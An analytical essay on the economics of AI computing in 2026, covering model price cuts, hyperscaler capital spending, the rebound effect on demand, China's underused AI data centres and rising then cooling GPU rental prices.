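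In 2026 the price gap between cheap and expensive models widened. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that on 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by about 80 per cent, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. The model's successor, GPT-6 Luna, costs $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5. Google planned to double the price of two of its Gemini 4 models on 1 December.

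Prices are also an unreliable guide to costs. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI announced an 80 per cent cut in Luna's price but named much smaller efficiency gains, including a 20 per cent fall in the cost of serving its models. Competition from cheap Chinese models probably explains some of the difference. Treating the price cut as a measure of computing saved would overestimate the saving several times over.

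### What the hyperscalers did next

The table gives capital spending in billions of dollars. The totals for 2024 and 2025 come from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, and the company figures for 2024 are calculated from its growth rates. The last column comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the same blog's summary of what the companies told investors in October.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
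|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Total | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |

These are company-wide figures, and Amazon's includes warehouses and delivery vehicles. Its cloud business accounted for 72 per cent of its spending in 2025.

Spending plans grew during the year. In February Angelo (2026) added up projections for 2026 and got more than $630 billion, and by July the range was $720 billion to $745 billion. The top of the range fell by $5 billion in October because suppliers delivered capacity to Microsoft late, so the cut is not a sign of weak demand. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) also gives a total above $720 billion. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four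 companies' total could reach $1 trillion.

Spending on this scale shows that DeepSeek did not frighten the hyperscalers, but it does not prove Cuban wrong, because telecom companies were also spending heavily just before their crash. He was right that little cash is left over. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash from their business that remains after capital spending, fell 70 per cent to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter.

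Companies can still change their building plans. In late 2024, before the DeepSeek scare, Microsoft slowed its building programme and abandoned leases on several gigawatts of data centres, then sped up again within months. But much of the spending is becoming harder to cancel. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases and $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun.

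### Tokens, and the computing behind them

The traffic that outside developers and companies send to Alphabet's AI models grew about 4.6-fold in the year to late October 2026. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) reported 7 billion tokens a minute. Its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) reported more than 16 billion, up from 10 billion a quarter earlier. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported nearly 32 billion by late October 2026, after a 40 per cent rise in three months.

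This can go into the identity for computing needed. If Alphabet's unit cost fell as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had in 2025, and if a unit is roughly a token, then

4.6 (growth in use) × 0.22 (cost per unit) ≈ 1

On those assumptions, Alphabet could have served more than four times as much traffic with about the same computing as the year before. The calculation is rough because the two periods overlap by only a few months, and Alphabet also needs chips for training, for search and YouTube, and for cloud customers who run their own models.

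Token counts are also an imperfect measure of use. In 2025 Google announced that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, and The Decoder objected that the number mostly reflected computing effort rather than real use. Reasoning models, for example, write long hidden notes before they answer. The objection hardly matters in the short run, because computing effort fills data centres whether or not it is useful. It matters more over several years, because engineers can reduce the number of wasted tokens. The price per token does not reflect such savings. Google already offers two Gemini 4 models at the same price per token, for example, and says that one of them, Argon, needs fewer tokens for each exchange.

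### When cheaper AI means more computing

The usual reply to Cuban is the rebound effect, which people in the industry often call the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in 1865. Its strength depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If the price falls in proportion to the computing needed per unit of use, total computing rises only when the elasticity is above 1.

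The next table shows what happens when both the price and the computing per unit fall to a tenth, for a constant elasticity.

| Elasticity | Growth in use | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | Falls by 68% |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | Falls by 37% |
| 1 | 10 times | No change |
| 1.11 | 12.9 times | Rises by 29% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | Rises to 3.2 times |

Demirer and colleagues' preferred estimate is 1.11. Several companies often sell access to the same open model (one that anyone can download and run) at different prices. The researchers used more than 32,000 daily observations to measure how much business a company gained when it became cheaper than others selling that model. The margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the true value could be above or below 1.

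It is also too high for the market as a whole, because a seller that cuts its price wins customers from other sellers of the same model, and those customers add nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. Demirer and colleagues therefore concluded that the rebound effect was unlikely to raise total computing in the short run. They did not rule out a larger effect over several years, since companies may need a long time to decide how to use AI.

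Elasticity covers only the response to price. People also use AI more as it gets better, and that growth can make up for a weak rebound. With an elasticity of 0.8, a tenfold efficiency gain would leave total computing unchanged if better models raised use by about a further 60 per cent. For Cuban to be right, elasticity must be below 1 and improvement in what AI can do must also slow down, or at least create less new work than efficiency saves.

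### OpenRouter's summer sale

A large discount in the summer of 2026 came close to an experiment on how price affects the use of AI. On 9 July OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions: Luna, the mid-range Terra and the powerful Sol. From 27 July to 14 August it sold Luna and Terra at half price through OpenRouter. Three days into the sale it also cut its own list prices, which brought the total discount to 90 per cent for Luna and 60 per cent for Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, compared with the weeks before. Use of Sol, which stayed at full price, rose only 1.1-fold, so most of the increase for Luna and Terra was not just the normal growth of a new model.

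The results look like a strong rebound. Customers used 13.8 times as much of Luna at a tenth of the price, so they spent 38 per cent more on it. Their spending on Terra more than doubled. The implied elasticities are about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

But a discount, unlike an efficiency gain, lowers the price of a token without reducing the chip time needed to produce it. If Luna had needed only a tenth of the computing per token, 13.8 times the use would have required 38 per cent more computing. Under a discount, it required close to 13.8 times as much. OpenAI could offer such a discount for three weeks to win customers, but nobody could run a data centre that way for years.

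Many of the users had also switched from other models. Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7 per cent to 7.8 per cent. About three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' models, and most of the rest came from older OpenAI models. When a customer moves from a rival to Luna, the work shifts from one data centre to another.

Not all of the growth came from customers switching from rivals, whose token counts rose slightly even as their combined share fell from 92.9 to 87.6 per cent. Total use on OpenRouter must therefore have grown by at least 6 per cent. Some of that increase would have happened anyway. The half-price offer also applied only on OpenRouter, so customers who normally bought from OpenAI directly had a good reason to move their work to OpenRouter for a few weeks.

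Usage after the sale is even harder to explain by price. When the offer ended, Luna and Terra doubled in price, though they stayed below their launch prices. Yet over the next six days customers used 38 per cent more tokens a day than during the sale. Only about a third of the customers who had tried the models were still using them, and OpenRouter said the increase was "mostly thanks to a few whales", its word for very large customers. A handful of companies with big new projects affected usage more than the price increase did.

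### Cheap rivals and hungry agents

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science and a long-standing critic of the AI boom, argued in June 2026 that efficient competitors could displace the expensive models that need so many chips. According to *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines* (Ma, 2026), Marcus says that the leading companies all build nearly the same product, so they face both price wars and high running costs, as airlines do, and that their chips lose value as newer ones appear.

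Most of this describes data centres that are unprofitable, not unused, just as an airline with thin margins still flies full planes. The part about efficient competitors is closer to Cuban's argument, and the evidence for it has become stronger. At the end of 2025, Tunguz (2025) observed that open models were 10 to 100 times cheaper than closed ones but, apart from a brief spike, had stayed at 22 to 25 per cent of the market on OpenRouter. Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* now puts Chinese open models alone at more than half. OpenRouter's customers are developers who can change models easily, so they probably move faster than most businesses. But Microsoft has also considered using DeepSeek in one of its products to save money.

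Hyperscalers expect large efficiency gains. Meta told investors in October that it expected to make its Muse models more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If it does this by using less computing, use of Muse will have to grow tenfold to keep the same chips busy.

AI use has already outgrown the time people have to read what it produces, so reading time need not limit further growth. Google handles 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers. Someone who reads 250 words a minute gets through about 330 tokens, so reading all of that text would keep nearly 100 million people busy without a break. Much of this traffic must be software passing text to models and back.

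Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, account for a growing part of such traffic. An agent writing a program may read the same files dozens of times and discard several attempts before anyone sees a result. Microsoft's Charles Lamanna said some users of the company's Copilot Cowork agent gave it hundreds of tasks a week and "the costs can go very high". Microsoft responded by charging for use and looking for cheaper models. Agents raise demand for computing but also give their owners a strong reason to economise on it, and it is unclear which effect will be larger.

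### How much computing video needs

Cuban made an exception for video. In 2025 Google's Gemini models turned each second of video into about 300 tokens, or 18,000 a minute. A minute of speech is about 200 tokens when transcribed, so a video of a speech contains about 90 times as many tokens as its transcript. The video figure is for only one frame a second, which is too few to follow a ball in flight.

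Making video takes even more electricity. In May 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that an open model called CogVideoX used 3.4 million joules, or 0.94 kilowatt-hours, to make a five-second clip. At that rate a minute of video would take about 11 kilowatt-hours, as much as 47,000 of Google's median text prompts. Energy use depends heavily on the model and its settings, and video models are becoming more efficient. A single one-minute clip would probably take more electricity than twelve five-second clips, because many video models compare every part of a clip with every other part, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the clip's length. Commercial models are still limited. Seedance 2.5, which OpenRouter (2026) reviewed in September, can make clips of up to 30 seconds, but only at modest resolution.

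Training on video could need the most computing of all. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. At Gemini's rate of 300 tokens per second of video, about 14 million hours of video would supply the same number. People upload that much to YouTube in less than three weeks, based on Google's older figure of 500 hours a minute. Training a model of V3's size on a full year of uploads would take nearly 20 times as much computing as training V3 did.

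Much of a video is repetition, such as a wall that looks the same in every frame. Yann LeCun, whose company AMI Cuban has backed, has long argued that models should predict a compressed description of what happens next, ignoring details that do not matter, instead of trying to predict every pixel. V-JEPA 2, which Meta built on this principle while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, learned from more than a million hours of video with only 1.2 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of what DeepSeek's V3 uses for a single token. If AMI can build useful world models this way, video may need far fewer data centres than Cuban expects.

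## China's unused AI data centres

In March 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that many of China's new AI data centres were unused. Developers had announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, and at least 150 were running by the end of 2024, but up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was reportedly idle. In July, Reuters (2025) described a glut that had led Beijing to restrict new projects. The reports came soon after DeepSeek had shown how little computing a good model could need, so China looked like an early example of what Cuban later predicted.

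### How much was idle

The 80 per cent figure is weak. MIT Technology Review took it from two Chinese outlets, Jiazi Guangnian and 36Kr, without explaining how they had measured it. The figure referred only to new capacity, and "up to" suggests a worst case. JPMorgan later repeated a much broader estimate, that as many as 80 per cent of all China's data centres might be idle. Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) ("China's computing glut is a false problem, but something more dangerous is happening") objected that this estimate lumps AI centres together with ordinary web hosting and cloud computing.

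Other estimates of idle capacity are lower but still large. *全国500座智算中心* (2026) ("China's 500 AI computing centres"), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites one from CAICT, a state think tank, and another from the research arm of the server maker Inspur. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the highest figure for use, which comes from the industry ministry.

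| Estimate | What it covers | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese press, early 2025 | New computing capacity | As little as 20% |
| Four Reuters sources, July 2025 | Centres backed by local governments | 20–30% |
| CAICT, for 2025 | Hours of AI chip time | 36.8% |
| Inspur, cited in 2026 | AI data centres nationwide | About 30% |
| Industry ministry, June 2026 | All computing facilities | 71.4% |

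Much of the disagreement is about what counts as use. Guancha describes a centre in western China, designed for about a thousand chips, where servers filled less than half the rack space and were less than 30 per cent used. Less than 15 per cent of the planned capacity was therefore in use, though the owner could have reported close to 50 per cent by counting occupied rack space. The ministry's 71.4 per cent may also be a count of occupied racks. The *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the Chinese government's 2024 plan for greener data centres, set a target of at least 60 per cent of rack space occupied by the end of 2025.

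CAICT's figure is the most useful because it measures chip time. About 3.8 billion chip-hours were available in 2025, and 1.4 billion were used. Nearly two-thirds of the chip time went unused, but that does not mean nearly two-thirds of the buildings were empty, since even a busy centre has quiet hours.

Idle capacity was also concentrated in certain data centres. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report on what AI data centres can do, found that usage varied widely and singled out the centres led by local governments and state companies. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 data centres of all kinds, with over 24 gigawatts of capacity, and called the assumption that China's data centres are empty "lazy". The largest tenant leases a fifth of national capacity. Both findings can be true if technology companies' data centres are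 full but those led by local governments are not.

### Officials, toymakers and a lottery printer

Local officials had good reasons to build AI data centres even without customers. Beijing wanted China to be self-sufficient in computing, and officials needed to show progress. According to Huxiu, their superiors judged them on money invested, racks installed and theoretical computing power. China had 458 tenders for AI computing centres in 2024, and one county in Shandong planned a centre costing 1.5 billion yuan (about $200 million). Reuters found that state investment in the procurement documents it reviewed rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Builders assumed that government bodies and state companies would buy the computing power.

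Many of the developers knew nothing about the business. Huxiu's *囤卡三年* (2026) ("Three years of hoarding chips") lists makers of toys, dyes and kitchen stoves, and a film company, among them. Rising share prices encouraged them. Hongbo, which prints lottery tickets, set up a computing subsidiary in 2022, and its shares rose nearly 600 per cent in 2023. A project manager told MIT Technology Review that some developers were mainly after the subsidised electricity and land that came with a data centre.

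Running one of these centres is much harder than filling it with chips. To train a large model, thousands of chips each do part of a calculation and combine their results before any of them can start the next step. One slow chip or connection delays all the chips. Guancha says a badly connected cluster of 1,000 chips can do less work than a well-tuned cluster of 200.

### Far from users, with the wrong chips

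Since 2022 the government had encouraged companies to build in the west, under a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing. The west has cheap land, cool weather and spare wind and solar power, but most customers are in the east. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, from an Australian security think tank, gives solar prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour in the west, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in some eastern regions.

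The Strategist reports that companies had to pay more to move large amounts of data, and that there were few skilled workers or local customers near the centres. These reasons are more convincing than distance, which is often blamed for making the centres too slow to respond. The programme aimed for a network delay of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, and Reuters reports that many remote centres missed that target. Even through a perfectly straight fibre, light needs about 16 milliseconds to cover the 3,300 kilometres from the capital of Xinjiang, in the far west, to Shanghai. Such a delay matters for high-speed share trading, but someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice it.

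Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, shows that a remote site can succeed. It has cheap power and is fairly close to Beijing, and it has attracted many large technology companies. In June 2026 its operating and planned capacity totalled about 12.5 gigawatts, much of it still only planned. It had 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025.

Differences between chips were a more serious problem. Some centres had Nvidia GPUs and others had Chinese chips such as Huawei's Ascend, which need different software. Programmers had written most AI software for Nvidia's chips, so customers who moved to Ascend had to adapt it. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, lists incompatible software, poor scheduling and poor coordination between buyers and sellers among the reasons why less advanced capacity was still underused in July 2026.

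Many centres were also too small to train leading models. CAICT estimates that this takes a cluster of about 10,000 advanced chips, which few local governments could afford. Smaller centres can serve finished models to users, but only with suitable equipment. DeepSeek's V3 needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at 8 bits per parameter. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so running V3 takes at least two servers with a fast connection between them.

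### How much of this was due to efficiency

The glut began before DeepSeek's R1 model made headlines in January 2025. Light Reading's *China's Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* (2024) reported "a huge amount" of excess capacity in September 2024 and blamed overbuilding, a lack of skills and inflated demand forecasts. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) described mismatched GPUs and idle centres a few weeks later. More efficient models may still have played a part, because an earlier DeepSeek model had set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024.

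DeepSeek's success made things worse for owners of data centres built for training. In 2023 dozens of Chinese companies wanted to train their own large models. MIT Technology Review reported that 144 companies had registered models with the government, but that only about a tenth were still investing in large-scale training by the end of 2024. Once DeepSeek released a model as good as R1 for free, other companies had even less reason to train their own. This saved computing mostly by letting many companies share one model, rather than by reducing the computing needed per unit of use.

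Cheap AI services also took customers from companies that rented out chips. Huxiu reports that the price per token in China has fallen 84 per cent since 2023, and that using a finished AI service costs about a tenth as much as renting chips to run a model. These services still need chips, but usually ones in a large technology company's data centre.

Total demand for computing did not fall. CFi.CN's *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) ("AI computing shortage persists"), a Chinese financial news report, cites analysts who put annual growth at 417 per cent for demand and 128 per cent for supply. If the new demand had spread evenly across all the chips, CAICT's figure for the share in use would have risen to

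36.8% × 5.17 ÷ 2.28 ≈ 83%

Huxiu still put average use at about 30 per cent in October 2026. The growth figures are rough, and people who sell computing have an interest in overstating demand. But even much slower growth would make it hard to argue that China's centres are idle because AI needs less computing. Efficiency probably explains some of the idle training capacity but very little of the other idle capacity.

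### Limits on building, and a national cloud

The government began to restrain construction before the worst reports appeared. In its 2024 plan, it said that cities should, in principle, plan no more large data centres if their existing ones had been open for a year and less than half the rack space was occupied. In early 2025 the state planning agency began a national survey. Shanghai's version, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于开展本市算力摸底工作的通知* (2025), asked companies how many chips they owned, what share of the chips were made in China and what share of their racks were in use.

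The agency also examined projects planned after 20 March 2025 more strictly and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the rules told Reuters that a new project would need a signed buyer for its computing power and a minimum rate of use. Developers were already losing confidence, cancelling more than 100 projects in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023.

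The industry ministry and the three state telecom companies planned a national cloud service to pool and resell spare computing power from existing centres. They aimed to connect public computing centres across the country in a standard way by 2028. A customer would say how much computing a job needed, and the service would choose the centre and the chips. This could work for many small, separate jobs, but it is much less suitable for training a large model, because chips in distant cities would spend most of their time waiting for each other's results.

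Subsidies also helped to fill the centres, though not always those in the west. Local governments had offered vouchers for computing since 2023, but The Strategist notes that Beijing and Shanghai drew customers east with more generous vouchers than some western cities offered. In November 2025 the government began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips.

Construction continued all the same. China's AI computing capacity was 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The ministry's figure for June 2026 was 37 per cent higher, although the 2025 figure came from a different agency. By then China had more than 500 AI data centres in use and nearly 400 planned or under construction. Towns and counties were still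 competing for them, according to Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks the government sees data centres as customers for its renewable power, which may partly explain this.

### Shortage and surplus in 2026

By late 2026, good AI computing was scarce in China. Alibaba's chief executive said almost no chips in its cloud servers were idle. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu raised their computing prices during the year, some by more than 30 per cent, according to Economic Daily's *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (2026). CFi.CN reports that the monthly rent of an H100 server around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November.

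Other capacity stayed idle. Huxiu found that new clusters of Chinese chips in smaller cities were 10 to 22 per cent used, and that one operator's monthly rent for low-end servers had fallen from 30,000 yuan to less than 6,000. At a western site designed for 100,000 Chinese chips, less than a fifth of the racks held equipment. Some projects never opened, including a computing centre in Guangzhou where work stopped in early 2026 after the developer ran out of money.

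At a conference in Shanghai in November, Zheng Zheng, an executive at a local network company, described three mismatches. Training AI models needs large clusters, while running them for users needs small ones. Chips are overbooked at busy hours and idle at others. Places with cheap power lack customers, and power is short where the customers are. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* quotes him as saying that surplus and shortage "exist at the same time, which is the real problem". For example, a customer who needs 10,000 connected GPUs cannot use 100 separate rooms that each hold 100 idle GPUs.

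American export controls made both the shortage and the surplus worse. The US has barred sales of the H100 to China since 2022, so companies that already had H100s could charge more for them, even after newer chips had made them less attractive elsewhere. Restricted access to such chips is the most serious cost burden for Chinese data centres, according to an analysis cited in *China's AI data center token costs hinge on access to advanced GPUs* (Huang, 2026). Owners of data centres without good chips gained nothing from the shortage and could not easily re-equip them with Chinese chips, because China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, could make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026 and Chinese companies wanted at least 4.2 million.

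The controls also led customers to go abroad, because Chinese companies can still rent advanced chips in other countries and use them over the internet. Huxiu reports that Chinese investors account for a third of the $49 billion invested in data centres in Johor, Malaysia. A Chinese AI company might therefore rent computing 4,000 kilometres away even if a data centre in its own province is half empty.

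### Who lost money

In the first half of 2026, Hongbo's revenue from computing fell 91 per cent from a year earlier, to 52 million yuan, and its computing subsidiary owed more than it owned. Qunxing, a toymaker, lost 15 million yuan on computing before overheads. People who bought shares in such companies at the height of the boom, when Hongbo was worth nearly 21 billion yuan, took much of the risk.

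Local governments and their financing companies, which borrow to pay for public projects, made up about 35 per cent of investors in AI data centres. Wen and Wang (2025) explain in *算力风暴* ("Computing storm") that these companies saw computing as a way to help the local economy and find new business for themselves. Many were already deep in debt, so local taxpayers may end up paying for the empty centres. In America, by contrast, Cuban expected private funds to take most of the losses.

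The sums are small by American standards. Reuters found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment for 2024, about $3.4 billion, which is less than 2 per cent of what the four largest American hyperscalers spent that year. That figure excludes private developers, but even with the technology companies included, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's AI build-out is 15 to 20 per cent as large as America's.

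Companies from other industries are still entering the business. Gaole, another toymaker that was losing money, won a computing contract worth 6.75 billion yuan in 2026. To finance it, Gaole arranged to sell about 4.9 billion yuan of equipment and rent it back.

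## What Nvidia's chips rented for in 2026

American owners publish even less than Chinese ones about how busy their chips are. But many rent chips to AI developers and to each other, and several firms track the rents. If data centres were running out of customers, as Cuban expects, rents should be among the first things to fall. Rents rose steeply for most of 2026, apart from a few short dips, but some began to fall in mid-October.

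### Why idle chips bring rents down

Chip rents are a better guide to spare capacity than token prices. A B200 does the same work this year as last year, so a change in its rent cannot come from a change in the product. Token prices fall whenever models become more efficient, even if every chip is busy.

Owners of idle chips have good reason to cut the rent, because a chip costs little to run once they have bought it. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, which costs about 17 cents an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner with no tenant is better off accepting almost any rent above that than leaving the chip switched off.

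Rents are an incomplete measure of the market. Hyperscalers use many of their chips themselves instead of renting them out. AI developers also take large blocks of chips on private contracts of four or five years, which are a poor guide to current supply. SemiAnalysis considers one-year contracts the most sensitive indicator, because they attract smaller customers and large ones that have run short of chips.

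### One chip, several prices

The main rental price indexes measure different things. Ornn, a startup, bases its index on completed rentals. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that traders can buy futures and options tied to that index, and that Ornn runs a marketplace for chip rentals. Silicon Data separately tracks contract rents and spot rents, which customers pay for immediate use without a long commitment. Platts, the part of S&P Global best known for oil prices, launched an American index in late November, so the index is too new to show a trend.

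SemiAnalysis averages prices from cloud companies and marketplaces, giving hyperscalers more weight than smaller providers, according to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. For the H100, it also surveys people who sign contracts.

In early December renting a B200 cost $8.92 an hour on Ornn's index and $6.62 on SemiAnalysis'. Both figures come from InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026) ("The AI bubble is holding firm"), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Ornn's figure was 35 per cent higher, so anyone who compared one firm's spring figure with the other's autumn figure could find a rise or fall that never happened. Both indexes had risen over three months, Ornn's by 40 per cent and SemiAnalysis' by 20 per cent.

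Advertised rents can also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

### Two years of falling rents, then a shortage

The H100, which Nvidia began selling in 2022, has the longest useful record of rental prices. These figures are from SemiAnalysis, in dollars per hour. The composite is its average across the market, and the range for one-year contracts covers the middle half of prices.

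| Period | Composite | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

Rents fell for two years as more H100s reached the market. Providers had spare chips and competed to rent them out before the next generation arrived. The midpoint of the one-year range then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the industry had expected rents to keep falling once Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, offered cheaper computing.

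The composite barely moved during those months despite the shortage, because providers that rent by the hour tend to keep their prices fixed for long periods. When demand rises, they sell out first and raise prices later. H100s rented by the hour were sold out from February, so a customer could see a price of about $2.80 and find nothing available.

SemiAnalysis attributed the new demand mainly to agents, coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and the spread of open models. It also named image and video generation as a major cause early in the year, which gives some support to the exception Cuban made for video. Supply problems also contributed to the shortage. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators delayed or abandoned new data centres. By spring, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

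Newer chips rose much more. The table follows the B200 on Ornn's index.

| Date in 2026 | B200 rent per hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| Late April | $4.95 |
| 30 May | $6.11 |
| Early September | $6.38 |
| 8 November | about $9.95 |
| 23 November | $9.07 |
| Early December | $8.92 |

Tunguz, who reported the spring figures, noticed that rents tended to jump around the time major AI models were released. By late October, rents had risen since January by about 120 per cent for the B200 and about 160 per cent for the H200, an older chip, according to Ornn's data. The B200 figure implies that the chip cost more to rent in January than in early March, so part of the spring surge was a recovery from a dip.

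Short falls in rents have misled people before. Rents slipped in June, and TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026) ("B200 rents slip") reported that traders on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events, doubted the B200's rent would return to its May high. By early September, the rent had passed that high.

Spot rents for Nvidia's B200 rose 28 per cent from May to November, while rents on one-year contracts rose 22 per cent and those on two-year contracts 14 per cent, according to Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* ("B200 spot rents up 28 per cent in six months"). The smaller rises on longer contracts suggest that customers expected the chip shortage to ease.

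### Signs of shortage outside the indexes

Large companies also behaved as if computing power was scarce. In July, Amazon raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia chips by 20 per cent, according to ARPU, a technology newsletter. Microsoft has repeatedly told investors since 2025 that customers want more capacity than it can supply. As a seller, Microsoft has some interest in saying this, but Amazon could not have sustained its price rise if customers had had plenty of alternatives.

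Nvidia's results are weaker evidence. On 17 November the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua. Companies were still buying chips, but possibly for data centres that had no power yet or would later have no users. Telecom suppliers also reported excellent sales until shortly before their customers failed.

In July, Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the AI boom's harshest critics, noted that Meta was talking about renting out some of its computing capacity. He took this as a sign that Meta did not need the capacity and had perhaps overbuilt. ARPU replied that a real oversupply would send rents crashing, and at the time they were rising. Both could be right, because one company can have too much capacity while others have too little. The first company's spare chips then go to a new tenant, and the data centre stays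 in use.

### November's price cuts

On 24 November, SemiAnalysis told clients that it saw signs that chip rents were cooling more broadly. Its first example was SpaceX, which had cut its rents for small groups of Blackwell chips by 20 to 35 per cent. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a report on the cuts from the Chinese financial news agency Cailianshe, also gave Ornn's latest figures. Rents for the B200 were down 9 per cent from their high on 8 November. Rents for the H200 had fallen 16 per cent from their high on 11 November, to $6.53, and those for the B300 had fallen 24 per cent since mid-October, to $10.87.

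Two reports in The Information, an American technology news site, described the same change from the sellers' side. *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to sublet servers they had rented. Subletting does not prove a glut, however. In the spring, SemiAnalysis had seen customers divide up and sublet their chips because rents were so high.

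Part of the new supply came from data centres in Southeast Asia. In November the US government barred Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips there, and the data centres began looking for other tenants. SemiAnalysis estimated that the rule affected about 300 megawatts of capacity. The head of General Compute, which rents out chips, guessed one gigawatt but did not think even that would cause an extreme glut. Ornn's head of markets told TechCrunch that the rule had caused a single small drop in spot rents.

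Weekly rental prices were also erratic. In the week to 28 November the B300 fell another 5.7 per cent, but the B200 rose 4.7 per cent and the H200 14.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

On 4 December SemiAnalysis published stronger evidence that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had fallen, by 10 per cent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contract lengths. 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) ("Nvidia's top chips see first monthly fall in rent: has demand collapsed?") relays SemiAnalysis' explanation that demand had not weakened. For most of 2026, AI developers and hyperscalers had taken nearly all new chips on five-year contracts. Few were left for shorter contracts, so the few deals made had distorted prices. Now Nvidia and several partners were bringing more than 600 megawatts to market,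 mostly on contracts of one to three years, and SpaceX was building as much as 3 gigawatts, which it planned to offer on short terms. A customer could already reserve 20,000 GB300s from February 2027 and negotiate the price.

This explanation fits the figures well, since rents fell most for the newest chips, whose supply was growing fastest. But fibre prices also fell because supply had grown, even though traffic was still doubling every year. Healthy demand therefore gives owners little protection if supply is growing faster.

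### SpaceX rents out its spare chips

SpaceX owns these data centres because it merged with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026. xAI had built the first of them, Colossus in Memphis, to train its own Grok models. SpaceX then rented much of its computing capacity to Grok's competitors. Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) argues that the rent from Anthropic and Google made it possible for SpaceX to sell shares to the public in June.

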